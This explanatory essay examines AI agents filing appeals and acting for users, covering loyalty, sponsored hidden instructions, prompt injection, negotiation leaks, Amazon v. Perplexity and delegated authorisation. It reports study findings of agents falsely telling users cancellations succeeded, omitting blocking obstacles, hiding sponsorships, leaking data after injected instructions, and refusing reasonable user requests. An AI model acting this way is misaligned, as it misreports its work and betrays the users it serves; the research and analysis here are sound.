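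Several start-ups and charities now offer AI tools that draft these appeals, mostly by matching the patient's records to the insurer's criteria and the medical literature. The tools' makers advertise high success rates, but those come from users who chose which refusals to contest. KFF's figures cover appeals of every kind, and mostly show how many more refusals could be appealed. If agents raised the appeal rate from 1% to 10% and the success rate stayed the same, reversals would rise from about four per 1,000 refusals to 44. The success rate would probably fall somewhat, because the few patients who appeal now are likely to include many with the strongest cases.

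Insurers automated their side of the claims process first. ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at the insurer Cigna flagged claims for rejection and that its doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches, refusing more than 300,000 claims in two months at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed this account. Refusing claims that quickly makes commercial sense as long as hardly anyone appeals. If one patient in ten appealed, each careless refusal would carry a real risk of extra work and a reversal. But an insurer could also use AI to answer appeals as easily as patients use it to write them. Patients would then benefit from a reviewer whom the insurer does not control.

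### More power, or a different place in the queue?

If an office can decide only a fixed number of appeals, an agent that files faster merely moves its user ahead of someone else. Urgent applications do this openly, since judges must decide them first. In Hesse, the average urgent case took 1.2 months in 2025, down from 1.5, while ordinary lawsuits took 20.7 months, up from 20. The change is small and may have other causes, but it is what one would expect if some claimants were gaining time at others' expense. People who cannot use an agent, or can afford only a poor one, would wait longer, which is part of what Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) call *Agentic Inequality*.

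So far, though, the courts' capacity does not appear to be fixed. Hesse's social courts completed almost 8% more cases in 2025 with the same 82 judges' posts. In Duisburg the backlog grew by only 4.4%, and cases took less time than the year before. American federal courts still close the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as before AI, although there are far more of these cases. By mid-2025, the number of docket entries, such as motions and orders, that these cases generated per court in their first 180 days was 158% above its earlier average. Judges may be working harder or giving each case less thought, but the statistics don't show which. The 2025 figures also don't show how the German courts will cope with the much larger rise in cases in 2026.

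When extra appeals correct real mistakes, the people who appeal gain without anyone else in the queue losing out. Germans filed about half a million objections against jobcentres in 2025, and officials fully or partly corrected their decision in a quarter to a third of the cases they completed. Objections rose 31% in the first seven months of 2026. If that continued all year and the success rate held, jobcentres would correct roughly 40,000 to 50,000 more decisions than in 2025. The success rate may not hold, since the new objections could be weaker, but even half as many corrections would matter a great deal to people living on a minimum income.

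If a jobcentre pays 40,000 more people after they object but keeps making the same mistakes, it still keeps most of its advantage, because everyone who does not object remains unpaid. Charging claimants a fee to object would protect that advantage by reducing the number of objections. A charge on the office for each decision it has to correct would work like the automatic payment for late answers in the housing example, and would also give the office a reason to welcome the one-page appeal with the payslip attached.

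## Keeping an agent loyal to its user

To pursue the tenant's appeal, an agent needs her payslips, access to her email and permission to write in her name. It will also learn how far behind she is with the rent and how little she would settle for. A lawyer who knew these things would owe her loyalty, but an AI agent usually runs on the computers of a company with its own commercial interests, and it reads websites and messages from the people she is in dispute with.

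### Platform agents and agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes agent advocates, which answer only to the user, from platform agents, which a platform company controls and designs to serve its own business. Most real agents would fall between the two.

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish intermediaries that represent one side, such as lawyers, from marketplaces such as eBay, which deal with both sides, take a share and decide what each may do, for instance by blocking attempts to swap contact details. They argue that an agent would give a company like eBay more influence than a website does. Targeted advertising relies on patterns across huge numbers of people and has little effect on most of them, but an agent that has handled a user's messages for years could tailor its influence to that person. Users would also compare fewer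 offers themselves, and they would find it hard to leave because a new agent would know nothing about them.

They expect platform agents to be the default for commercial reasons. Platform companies already have the users, whose data helps train better agents. The companies have spent billions on AI, want a return, and can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Newer AI companies are not an obvious alternative, since some also hope to become platforms. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

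One objection is that people may prefer platform agents, which are likely to be more convenient. Another is that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, whoever controls it. A company that starts out building advocates may also change its mind once it has enough users to exploit. Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that any shift towards advocates is worthwhile and that agents have an advantage over earlier attempts to escape the platforms. An agent could combine several social media feeds or messaging services for its user, so she would not have to persuade her friends to move with her.

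That answer does not show that many people would choose an advocate. The developer could still change its mind, so Kapoor and colleagues want capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer. They also propose credentials that show what an agent can do and who is responsible for it, and clearinghouses that check transactions between agents for collusion and fraud.

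### Who controls each layer

An agent has several layers, and different people can change them. A user who trusts the company behind the app may still rely on a model from another company and a search tool from a third.

| Layer | Who can change it | How it could work against the user | Could she tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model's developer | It favours some companies or plays down their faults | Rarely, without testing many answers |
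| Policies and hidden instructions | The provider of the app | They promote a sponsor or rule out certain complaints | She would see a refusal, but often not a bias |
| User's instructions | The user | A vague request leaves the agent to guess | Yes, if she rereads them |
| Memory | The user and the provider, and outsiders if the agent saves their text | An old or planted entry overrides what she wants now | Only if she can inspect it |
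| Tools | The tools' makers, and whoever selects them | A search tool leaves out results, or a form sends data to someone else | Only with a full log |
| Hosting and updates | Whoever runs the servers | The operator reads her files, replaces the model or closes the service | She may notice a closure, but not someone reading her files |

The tenant's own instructions are the layer she controls best, but the provider can override them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the provider's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, generally take priority over the user's. If she asks for the cheapest removal van and the system prompt tells the model to recommend a partner company, the model has to reconcile her request with an instruction she doesn't know about.

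Training is even harder to inspect. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and asked about each story in 25 ways. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The bias of xAI's models was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean always favouring their maker and never favouring any other company.

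In one of the most biased answers, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and advised keeping the subscription. That advice is defensible, and the bias shows only when researchers compare hundreds of such answers, so a customer who asks an agent whether to complain about its maker has no practical way to detect it. Finke and Casper could not establish whether the companies intended the bias.

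### When the provider has a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle hidden commercial instructions. They set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as an otherwise similar one. Eighteen models recommended it more than half the time, and the rates for leading models ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

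Some users asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a user who checked every fact would still not have discovered the conflict of interest. Telling the models to serve only the customer helped with many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini then recommended the sponsored flight more often in nearly every case. Models released since then may behave differently.

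Users can partly protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. When users asked for the table first, the open-weight models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The table puts the two prices side by side, which makes it hard to recommend the more expensive flight.

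Another of their tests is closer to the tenant's situation. The models had instructions in their system prompt to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and the user described serious money problems. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 96% of their replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all of theirs. Maier and colleagues doubt that better-informed users or price-comparison sites would solve this. A table comparing payday loans would only help the tenant find the least bad one.

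Without such instructions, a general-purpose assistant may side with the buyer. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) notes that an assistant comparing several brands has no reason to favor one merchant's revenue over another's, and recommends that merchants who want a salesperson use a separate, openly commercial agent. This suggests that much of the danger comes from what the provider adds to the model. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility that these additions could also be political, with a party paying to influence answers about politics.

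### Attacks from the other side

Outsiders can also turn an agent against its user without the provider's help. In prompt injection, someone places instructions to AI agents in a web page, email or document. The model receives both the user's request and the page as text, and it may follow a sentence in the page as if the user had written it. A letter from the other side in a dispute could contain an instruction, invisible to a human reader, for the agent to accept the offer.

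*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models as personal agents that booked and bought things on simulated platforms. In some trials, a product review asked AI assistants to put personal details in the notes to the seller. A requested detail reached the seller in 41% of these trials, compared with 0.7% when the review was absent. Adding two fields marked "recommended" to an ordinary form raised the share of trials in which the agent sent unnecessary information from 2.4% to 58%. An extra box on a housing office's website might therefore be enough for the office to learn more than it should about a tenant, without any hidden attack.

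Paying for a better position on the page had little effect in Liu's tests when the placement was labelled as sponsored. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that shopping agents penalise products labelled "Sponsored" but favour those the platform endorses. If so, a platform could sell its endorsement instead. More careful reasoning may not protect agents from such influence. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that six leading models were highly susceptible to persuasive page design, and that extra reasoning changed which designs influenced them but did not remove the effect.

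The other side can also ask the agent for its user's bargaining limit. Suppose the tenant is trying to recover a deposit, would accept 500, and could get at most 900. In a second study, Liu (2026, *Faithful Delegates?*) wrote a simple rule-based negotiator that won on average 70% of the gap between the user's limit and the best available result, which here would mean 780. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit, the same negotiator won none of the gap, so the tenant would get exactly 500. Liu programmed the other side to exploit any disclosure fully, which real opponents often fail to do.

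The 17 open-weight models in this study negotiated mostly with simulated institutions such as insurers, landlords and refund desks. Depending on the model, they disclosed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In nearly half the agreements they reached, the models broke at least one duty to the user, for instance by sharing a document without permission. A high rate of completed deals is therefore poor evidence of loyalty. Liu ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

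Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, measured leaks more finely. They gave each private fact a weight w from 1 to 3 for how damaging its disclosure would be, and a score s from 0 to 1 for how much of it an opponent could work out from the agent's reply. The leakage for the whole reply is

L = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ).

Suppose the tenant's agent is negotiating the repayment of her rent arrears. Her private facts are the most she can pay each month (weight 3), the date by which she needs an agreement (weight 2) and a recent quarrel with her employer (weight 1). A reply that reveals the monthly figure (score 1) and hints at the date (score 0.33) has a leakage of (3 + 0.66 + 0) / 6, or 61%.

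On average, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11% by this measure, GPT-5.5 leaked 19% and Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, leaked 58%. Huang and colleagues then trained small models against a simulated opponent that tried to infer private facts from their replies. Llama-3.1-8B's leakage fell from 37% to 6%, lower than Claude Opus 4.8's, and the model became slightly better at the task. It was still worse than Claude at deciding correctly when someone had planted misleading evidence.

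### Failures that the agent does not report

A loyal agent also tells the user when something has gone wrong. In Liu's booking study, some platforms obstructed attempts to cancel a service. In 184 of the 440 cancellations that agents failed to complete, they told the user that the cancellation had succeeded, so the user would discover the mistake only when the next bill arrived.

OpenAI reported a related problem with its own models in November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

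The missing file might be the payslip on which the tenant's whole appeal depends. With the office's receipt and a copy of what the agent sent, she could check the agent's work before the deadline. She needs both records anyway in case of a dispute with the office.

### Three ways to run an agent

The simplest choice is the provider's own app, which usually offers the strongest models and needs no technical skill. But one company then controls everything except the user's instructions and perhaps part of the memory, and it can change the hidden instructions overnight. The app may serve the tenant well against a housing office in which the provider has no interest, but it is a poor choice for a complaint against the provider or one of its advertisers.

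An independent service can build its agent on a provider's model. A legal-aid charity, for example, could write its own system prompt, keep the case files and choose the tools, and it would have no reason to promote payday loans. It would still depend on the model's developer to train and update the model and to keep selling access. Kapoor and colleagues consider this arrangement too fragile for the long term. The charity could reduce the risk by testing every new version on old cases and being able to switch to another model.

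An open-weight model gives the user the most control. Once she or a tenants' association downloads it, the developer cannot alter that copy or read her files. The association can publish the system prompt and keep a log of changes. But it cannot easily undo biases from training, and Finke and Casper's results for DeepSeek show that open-weight models can have such biases too. Few tenants could run such a system themselves, so most would have to trust whoever ran it for them, as Italy's Five Star Movement had to trust the association behind Rousseau.

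An agent that its users control can still be incompetent. In Liu's booking study, open-weight models completed from 2% to 82% of tasks without failing the user in any way. An association that picked a weak model could give its members an agent that answered only to them and still sent their private details to the housing office. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that an association could train a modest model to keep secrets about as well as a leading one, though someone would have to pay for the training and the computers.

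Filters and better instructions need fewer resources, but they have achieved less. Liu tried a checklist of the user's interests and a filter that removed reviews, promotional labels and optional form fields. Neither raised the success rate by more than nine points. Asking the user to approve everything would prevent most betrayals, but it would leave her doing much of the work. The more faithful models in Liu's study asked fewer unnecessary questions and were better at recognising when a question was needed, such as before sharing a detail that the user had asked them to check with her.

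### Legal duties of loyalty

Human agents have faced the same temptations for centuries, and the law has rules for them. A lawyer or trustee is a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests before their own. American agency law, as Liu summarises it, requires agents to be loyal, stay within their authority, keep secrets, be honest with the person they represent and pursue that person's case diligently.

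An AI system cannot be sued or lose a professional licence, so most proposals place the duty of loyalty on the company behind it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that a conversational agent currently owes its user no fiduciary duty, and could favour an advertiser without her knowledge. Under such a duty, the company would have to disclose the conflict of interest, and the agent might have to decline to answer if it was serious enough. Secretly instructing the agent to prefer certain sellers would be a clear breach, by the reasoning in *AI Agents and the Law*.

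*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) extends the fiduciary duty to training, personality and memory, because developers control all three and profit when people keep using the product. Under this duty, a developer could not train an agent to prolong conversations at the user's expense. The paper proposes that independent reviewers check whether the training serves users' interests, and that developers justify in writing any choice that puts engagement first.

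*New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* (Reisman and Whitt, 2024) distinguishes an agent's capability from its relationship to the user. Developers have concentrated on capability, which by itself could produce an excellent agent that serves someone other than its user. Reisman and Whitt doubt that pressing large companies to align their products with users' interests will achieve much, and want people to be able to choose agents that owe them care and loyalty.

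Enforcing the duty would be difficult. The tenant would have to prove a bias that shows up only across hundreds of conversations with other people, whereas a client whose lawyer took money from the other side can prove it with a bank record. A regulator or consumer group could run tests like those of Wu and colleagues on her behalf, but it would need a legal right to see the agent's hidden instructions and would have to publish the results. Penalties would also need to be based on the pattern across conversations, so that she did not have to show which of her own answers the sponsor had influenced.

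### Confidentiality

People tell lawyers the truth partly because the other side usually cannot force the lawyer to repeat it. This protection does not automatically cover an AI agent. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in United States v. Heppner that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. That month, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused in Warner v. Gilbarco to order a plaintiff who had no lawyer to hand over the material she had prepared with ChatGPT, because the law protects a party's own preparations for a lawsuit.

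The Michigan ruling is more helpful to someone like the tenant, but she can't rely much on one judge's decision, and it may not cover conversations from before she thought of going to court. If she asks an agent in March whether she has to declare a cousin who sometimes sleeps on her sofa, and then loses her rent support in June, the office's lawyers would very much want to see the March conversation.

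If the agent ran on the user's own computer, no provider would hold a copy of her records. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest an encrypted private cloud for agents that need more computing power than she has at home. Neither would stop a court from ordering her to produce the records, so technical safeguards cannot replace legal ones. Legislators could extend privilege to agents that meet a duty of loyalty, much as it covers lawyers but not every friend who gives legal advice. Until then, an agent should warn its user before she types something that could hurt her case and let her delete records it no longer needs.

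### Agents supplied by the state

Some governments now offer their own agents. In *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, Parazzoli and Monge (2026) mention Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out government services through a chat window, Abu Dhabi's TAMM, which is developing conversational access to services that involve several agencies, and Estonia's Bürokratt, a digital assistant built on the country's long-established links between public databases. They distinguish agents that a government deploys from those that citizens bring to it. A government controls the agents it deploys and is accountable for them, they write, but when a citizen brings an agent, the government cannot choose the model, see the prompt or be sure that the citizen meant what the agent submitted.

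An AI agent supplied by the government works well when the citizen and the government want the same thing. If a tenant needs to register a new address, both want the database to be correct, and an agent with direct access to it will probably do better than any she could run herself. But if she appeals a refusal, the government supplies the agent and also made the decision she is contesting. The agent might never lie to her and still fail to mention an emergency payment that the refusal letter left out. If she asks it whether her case is weak, the office that refused her may be able to read the question.

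Governments already pay public defenders and legal aid lawyers to represent people against the state, and these lawyers owe their loyalty to the client. A state-funded agent could follow the same model if a body outside the housing office ran it, kept its records where the office could not see them, and published its hidden instructions. A simple test of its loyalty is to give it cases the office got wrong and see how often it recommends an appeal.

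### What a loyal agent should refuse

An agent's loyalty should have limits, as a lawyer's does. It should refuse to fake a medical certificate or threaten the official who handles a claim. It may keep its user's secrets, but it may not lie. For example, a tenant's agent may decline to say how little she would accept, but it may not invent another offer.

Huang and colleagues similarly let their agents withhold information only where the user was free to do so. They excluded cases in which the law requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals on an immigration form. They also checked whether models trained to keep secrets had started lying instead. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, at similar rates before and after training.

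Agents can also refuse too much. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models that represented one person in conversations with another. Li works for Pine AI, which sells such an agent. Nine models mostly resisted pressure from the other side while doing what their own user asked. Three failed in more than half the trials, mainly because they refused reasonable requests from their own user, such as summarising her notes. Li and Shi found that their methods for reducing leaks increased refusals, and suspected that the trade-off was unavoidable. A later result on the same benchmark suggests it may be avoidable, because a small model trained by Huang and colleagues' method refused far less often than before (11% of trials, down from 42%) and also leaked slightly less.

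Providers currently decide most of what an agent will refuse. Kapoor and colleagues worry that this gives companies a way to govern their users, because a restriction built into an agent takes effect before anyone can object to it. Unlike a rule against forging documents, a rule against helping with complaints about the provider would have no basis in law, but a user might be unable to tell it from a safety measure. Legislators should therefore decide what counts as fraud and what a claimant has to disclose. Providers could add their own restrictions, but they should publish them and let an outside body review them.

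Users of open-weight models can remove many of these restrictions, so an office cannot assume that every agent will refuse to forge a payslip. It still has to check documents with employers or the tax authority, as it did when people forged them by hand.

The agent should be less restrictive when a request risks harming only the user. If the tenant insists on an appeal that will probably fail, the agent should explain why and then file it if she still wants to, because the risk is hers to take. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* likewise warns that an agent that overrules its user for her own good could deny her autonomy. If the agent does refuse a request, it should say so plainly and explain why while she still has time to get help elsewhere. Secretly writing a bad appeal because it disapproved would harm her more than refusing.

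## Whether an agent may act for its user on platforms and in public services

Even a loyal agent is no use to the tenant if the housing office can shut it out. Institutions can do this in several ways. A company can forbid agents in its terms of service, sue the firm that makes them, or use software to block visitors that click too fast or too evenly to be human. A login page can require a new code from the user's phone at every visit, which stops the agent from working while she is asleep. An office can also offer only web pages designed for people, so that a redesigned form stops the agent even if no one intended it to.

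The leading court case on the subject is about shopping, but the same question arises on any website where people log in.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an American AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can search Amazon's store and buy things through the user's own account. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get round it. Perplexity also declined to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string, the text that tells a website what browser is visiting. Amazon could have used that text to recognise and block the Assistant.

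In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop AI shopping through Comet, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet was hiding from its security checks, and that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse by not offering to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Amazon had commercial reasons too. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes that Amazon was testing its own agent, "Buy For Me", which buys from other companies' websites.

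Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity and that authorisation from Amazon's customers made no difference. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users consent to it.

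eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the injunction barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold just before the end of the week the judge had allowed for an appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

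### Why the user's own computer mattered

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The central question in Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the three-judge panel is who "accesses" Amazon when the Assistant shops, and the answer depends on the route the data take. When a user asks for a kettle, for example, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The browser, running on the user's computer, then sends the request to Amazon. As *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

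The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person. It held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). So the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool, and Amazon allows its customers access. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, a customer who used the Assistant might herself be committing a crime.

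The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It reasoned that customers who disliked how the Assistant shopped would blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use, rather than Amazon. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court considered the evidence of a cybersecurity risk limited. The court thought an injunction would reduce consumers' choice and hold back a new technology.

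EFF, which filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically correct. The Software & Information Industry Association disagreed, arguing in a brief described in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) that the judges had overlooked how much control Perplexity has over the Assistant. This objection has some merit, because Perplexity's servers choose every click, and a customer may not look at the screen until the product is in the basket. But if courts ignored who made the request, it would be hard to distinguish the Assistant from a browser that fills in an address automatically.

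An agent that runs in the tenant's browser is fairly safe under the CFAA, at least in the western states. Ropes & Gray think a court might decide differently about an agent that contacts a website's servers directly, as one would if it ran on a company's servers and logged in for her. But she needs that kind of agent if it is to check for an answer every morning for eight weeks while her laptop is shut, or if she owns only a phone.

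### What the ruling left open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws on the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. In a footnote, they added that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service.

An earlier case suggests how much that footnote could help Amazon. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with it under the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law. But according to Ropes & Gray, the lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on collecting the profiles.

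Contract law may also shift the risk to users. Amazon's customers have agreed to its conditions, so if an agent's visit to the store counts as the customer's own, the customer is the one who breaks them. Eric Goldman, a law professor who also comments on the case, worries that people could incur serious liability without knowing it if every website set its own rules on agents. But he also thinks website owners need some power to refuse visitors, because some are attackers, and he expects no easy answer.

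The Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that did not match what Perplexity's own servers did. The ruling depends on what those servers did, so the whole question could reopen if the judges are found to have had the facts wrong.

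Without waiting for the courts, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent had broken the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon's spokesperson said that agents should respect a business's wish not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Nothing in the August ruling prevents this, because it gave Perplexity the right not to be treated as a hacker but no right of access. Meta can bargain with Amazon, but a charity that offered its members an agent advocate would have much less to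 bargain with.

### Who may act for someone before a public office

A housing office, unlike a shop, cannot choose its customers. Its tenants have a right to appeal, and most public bodies already have rules that let another person or an organisation act for someone. In the United States, a taxpayer can use a form to let a firm see her tax records, but she has to appoint a qualified person, such as a lawyer or an accountant, to argue her case. The Dutch system DigiD Machtigen lets people authorise a friend to use a particular public service for them, and the friend logs in under his own name. In France, Aidants Connect does much the same for trained helpers who assist people without digital skills.

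Software cannot be a representative in this sense because it has no legal personality. An AI agent could still be the tenant's tool, as in the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, so that whatever it files counts as her own filing. Or it could be the tool of a charity she has appointed, and the charity would sign for it. The first arrangement is simpler, but if the agent reports her income wrongly and the office later demands the money back, she has to pay. A charity can at least insure itself against such mistakes.

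Britain's tax authority, HMRC, comes closest to accepting agents. Businesses that file VAT returns generally have to use software rather than a web page. The software's maker registers with HMRC, and the taxpayer logs in to approve the software and must renew the approval every 18 months. The software also has to send details of the device in use, which help HMRC spot fraud. HMRC designed this system for accounting packages, but the rules concern authorisation and the format of the return, so an agent built on a language model could in principle file the same way.

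Few other services are as open. The governments of Ukraine, Abu Dhabi and Estonia own and run the assistants that Parazzoli and Monge described. Some agencies have opened data to outside agents. The US Census Bureau, for example, has published software that lets a language model query its statistics. The software is useful to journalists, but it does not let anyone file an appeal.

### Permission that the user can limit and withdraw

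The crudest way for a user to authorise an agent is to give it her password. The agent can then do everything she can, a public office cannot tell the two apart, and she can end the agent's access only by changing the password.

OAuth, the standard behind the permission screens you see when an app requests access to your calendar, is a better method and has existed for more than a decade. If the housing office adopted it, the tenant's agent would send her to the office's own login page, which would list the permissions the agent was requesting, such as reading her file and submitting documents in one appeal. If she agreed, the office would issue a token, a long code that works only for those actions and expires on a set date. The agent would attach the token to each request and never see her password. She could cancel the token at any time, and the office could tell from its log which actions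 were hers and which were the agent's.

Most of the protection comes from limiting the agent's scope, the list of actions it is permitted to take. If a hidden instruction in a letter takes over the agent, it can do little damage when it can only add a payslip to a file, but it could ruin her if it can withdraw the appeal or change the bank account for the rent support. Those actions should need her confirmation each time, even though this means the agent can't take them while she is asleep.

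OAuth by itself tells the office which software is asking, but little about who runs it or what its user has told it to do. Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2025 to add two credentials to it, one describing the agent and one recording what the user has delegated. Several newer standards deal with other parts of the problem:

- The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives an AI model a uniform way to find out what a service can do and to use it.
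- Agent2Agent, from Google, does the same for messages between one agent and another.
- Web Bot Auth, still in development, has automated visitors sign their requests cryptographically, so that a website can check who is behind them. A user-agent string proves nothing, because any program can copy another's.

None of them helps if the office has only a web form. A machine-readable service would publish the fields an appeal needs, return a signed receipt with the time, and send a standard code for the reason alongside any refusal letter. If the code were "no proof of income", the agent could find the payslip at once, and forty-one tenants could discover far more easily that they had the same problem.

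### Meeting the office's objections

The office has reasons to be wary of letting agents act for tenants. Agents could file false claims or too many claims. A company that holds tokens for thousands of tenants would attract thieves. When something goes wrong, the tenant, the agent's maker and the office may blame one another.

Scoped tokens deal with much of the security problem. A rule that users are responsible for any filing they authorise, unless an organisation has signed for it, settles most disputes about blame. Preventing fraud mainly requires checking documents, whether a person or an agent submits them.

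How the office limits the load matters a great deal to honest users. Suppose a charity's agent files appeals for 300 tenants on the same day, each against one refusal. An ordinary defence against automated traffic could restrict the office to accepting 20 filings a day from any one internet address. The last 20 appeals would then arrive on the fifteenth day, and with a 14-day deadline those tenants would lose their right to appeal. A limit of one open appeal per person for each decision would let all 300 in at once and still stop one person from filing 300. It would restrict the queue to people who have something to appeal against, though it would not give the office more reviewers.

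Whether agents should have to identify themselves is a harder question. An office can reasonably want to know when it is dealing with an agent, for instance so that it can send data instead of a web page or warn the agent's maker about a fault. But Perplexity's experience shows why makers avoid disclosure. Agents that identify themselves are easier to block and would be blocked first. A duty to disclose would work much better if institutions also had a duty not to refuse a properly authorised request merely because software sent it. An office could still suspend an agent that filed forged documents, provided it gave reasons and let the agent's users file by other means in the meantime.

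### The price of proving who you are

To enforce a limit per person, the office must be able to tell whether two requests come from the same person. For an appeal, the tenant loses little privacy, because the office already has her name. But identity checks are unreliable. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2019 that only 38% of the Universal Credit claimants who tried the government's Verify system could prove their identity online with it. Checks can also exclude more honest people than cheats. If 2% of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and a check stops 90% of those but also turns away 6% of honest claimants, it prevents 18 frauds and shuts out about 59 people with a genuine claim. An office that introduces such a check needs a counter or phone line for people who are wrongly turned away, and their filing date should be the day they first tried.

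Anonymity matters more when someone reports a bribe or comments on a bill. Residents of Arua could text complaints to officials without giving a name, and some might not have complained otherwise. But an official who gets 5,000 anonymous messages cannot tell whether they came from 5,000 people or from one person with an agent.

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a way out in 2024, which they call personhood credentials. A trusted issuer, perhaps a passport office, checks once that someone is a real person who does not yet have a credential, and certifies a secret number s that stays on her phone. When she contacts a service with the name d, her phone computes a pseudonym

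p = H(s, d),

where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It also sends a mathematical proof that an issuer has certified s, without revealing s or her name. The same person always gets the same p at the same service, so the service can count her once however many messages her agent sends. At another service she gets a different p, and the two cannot compare notes to find out that she is the same person.

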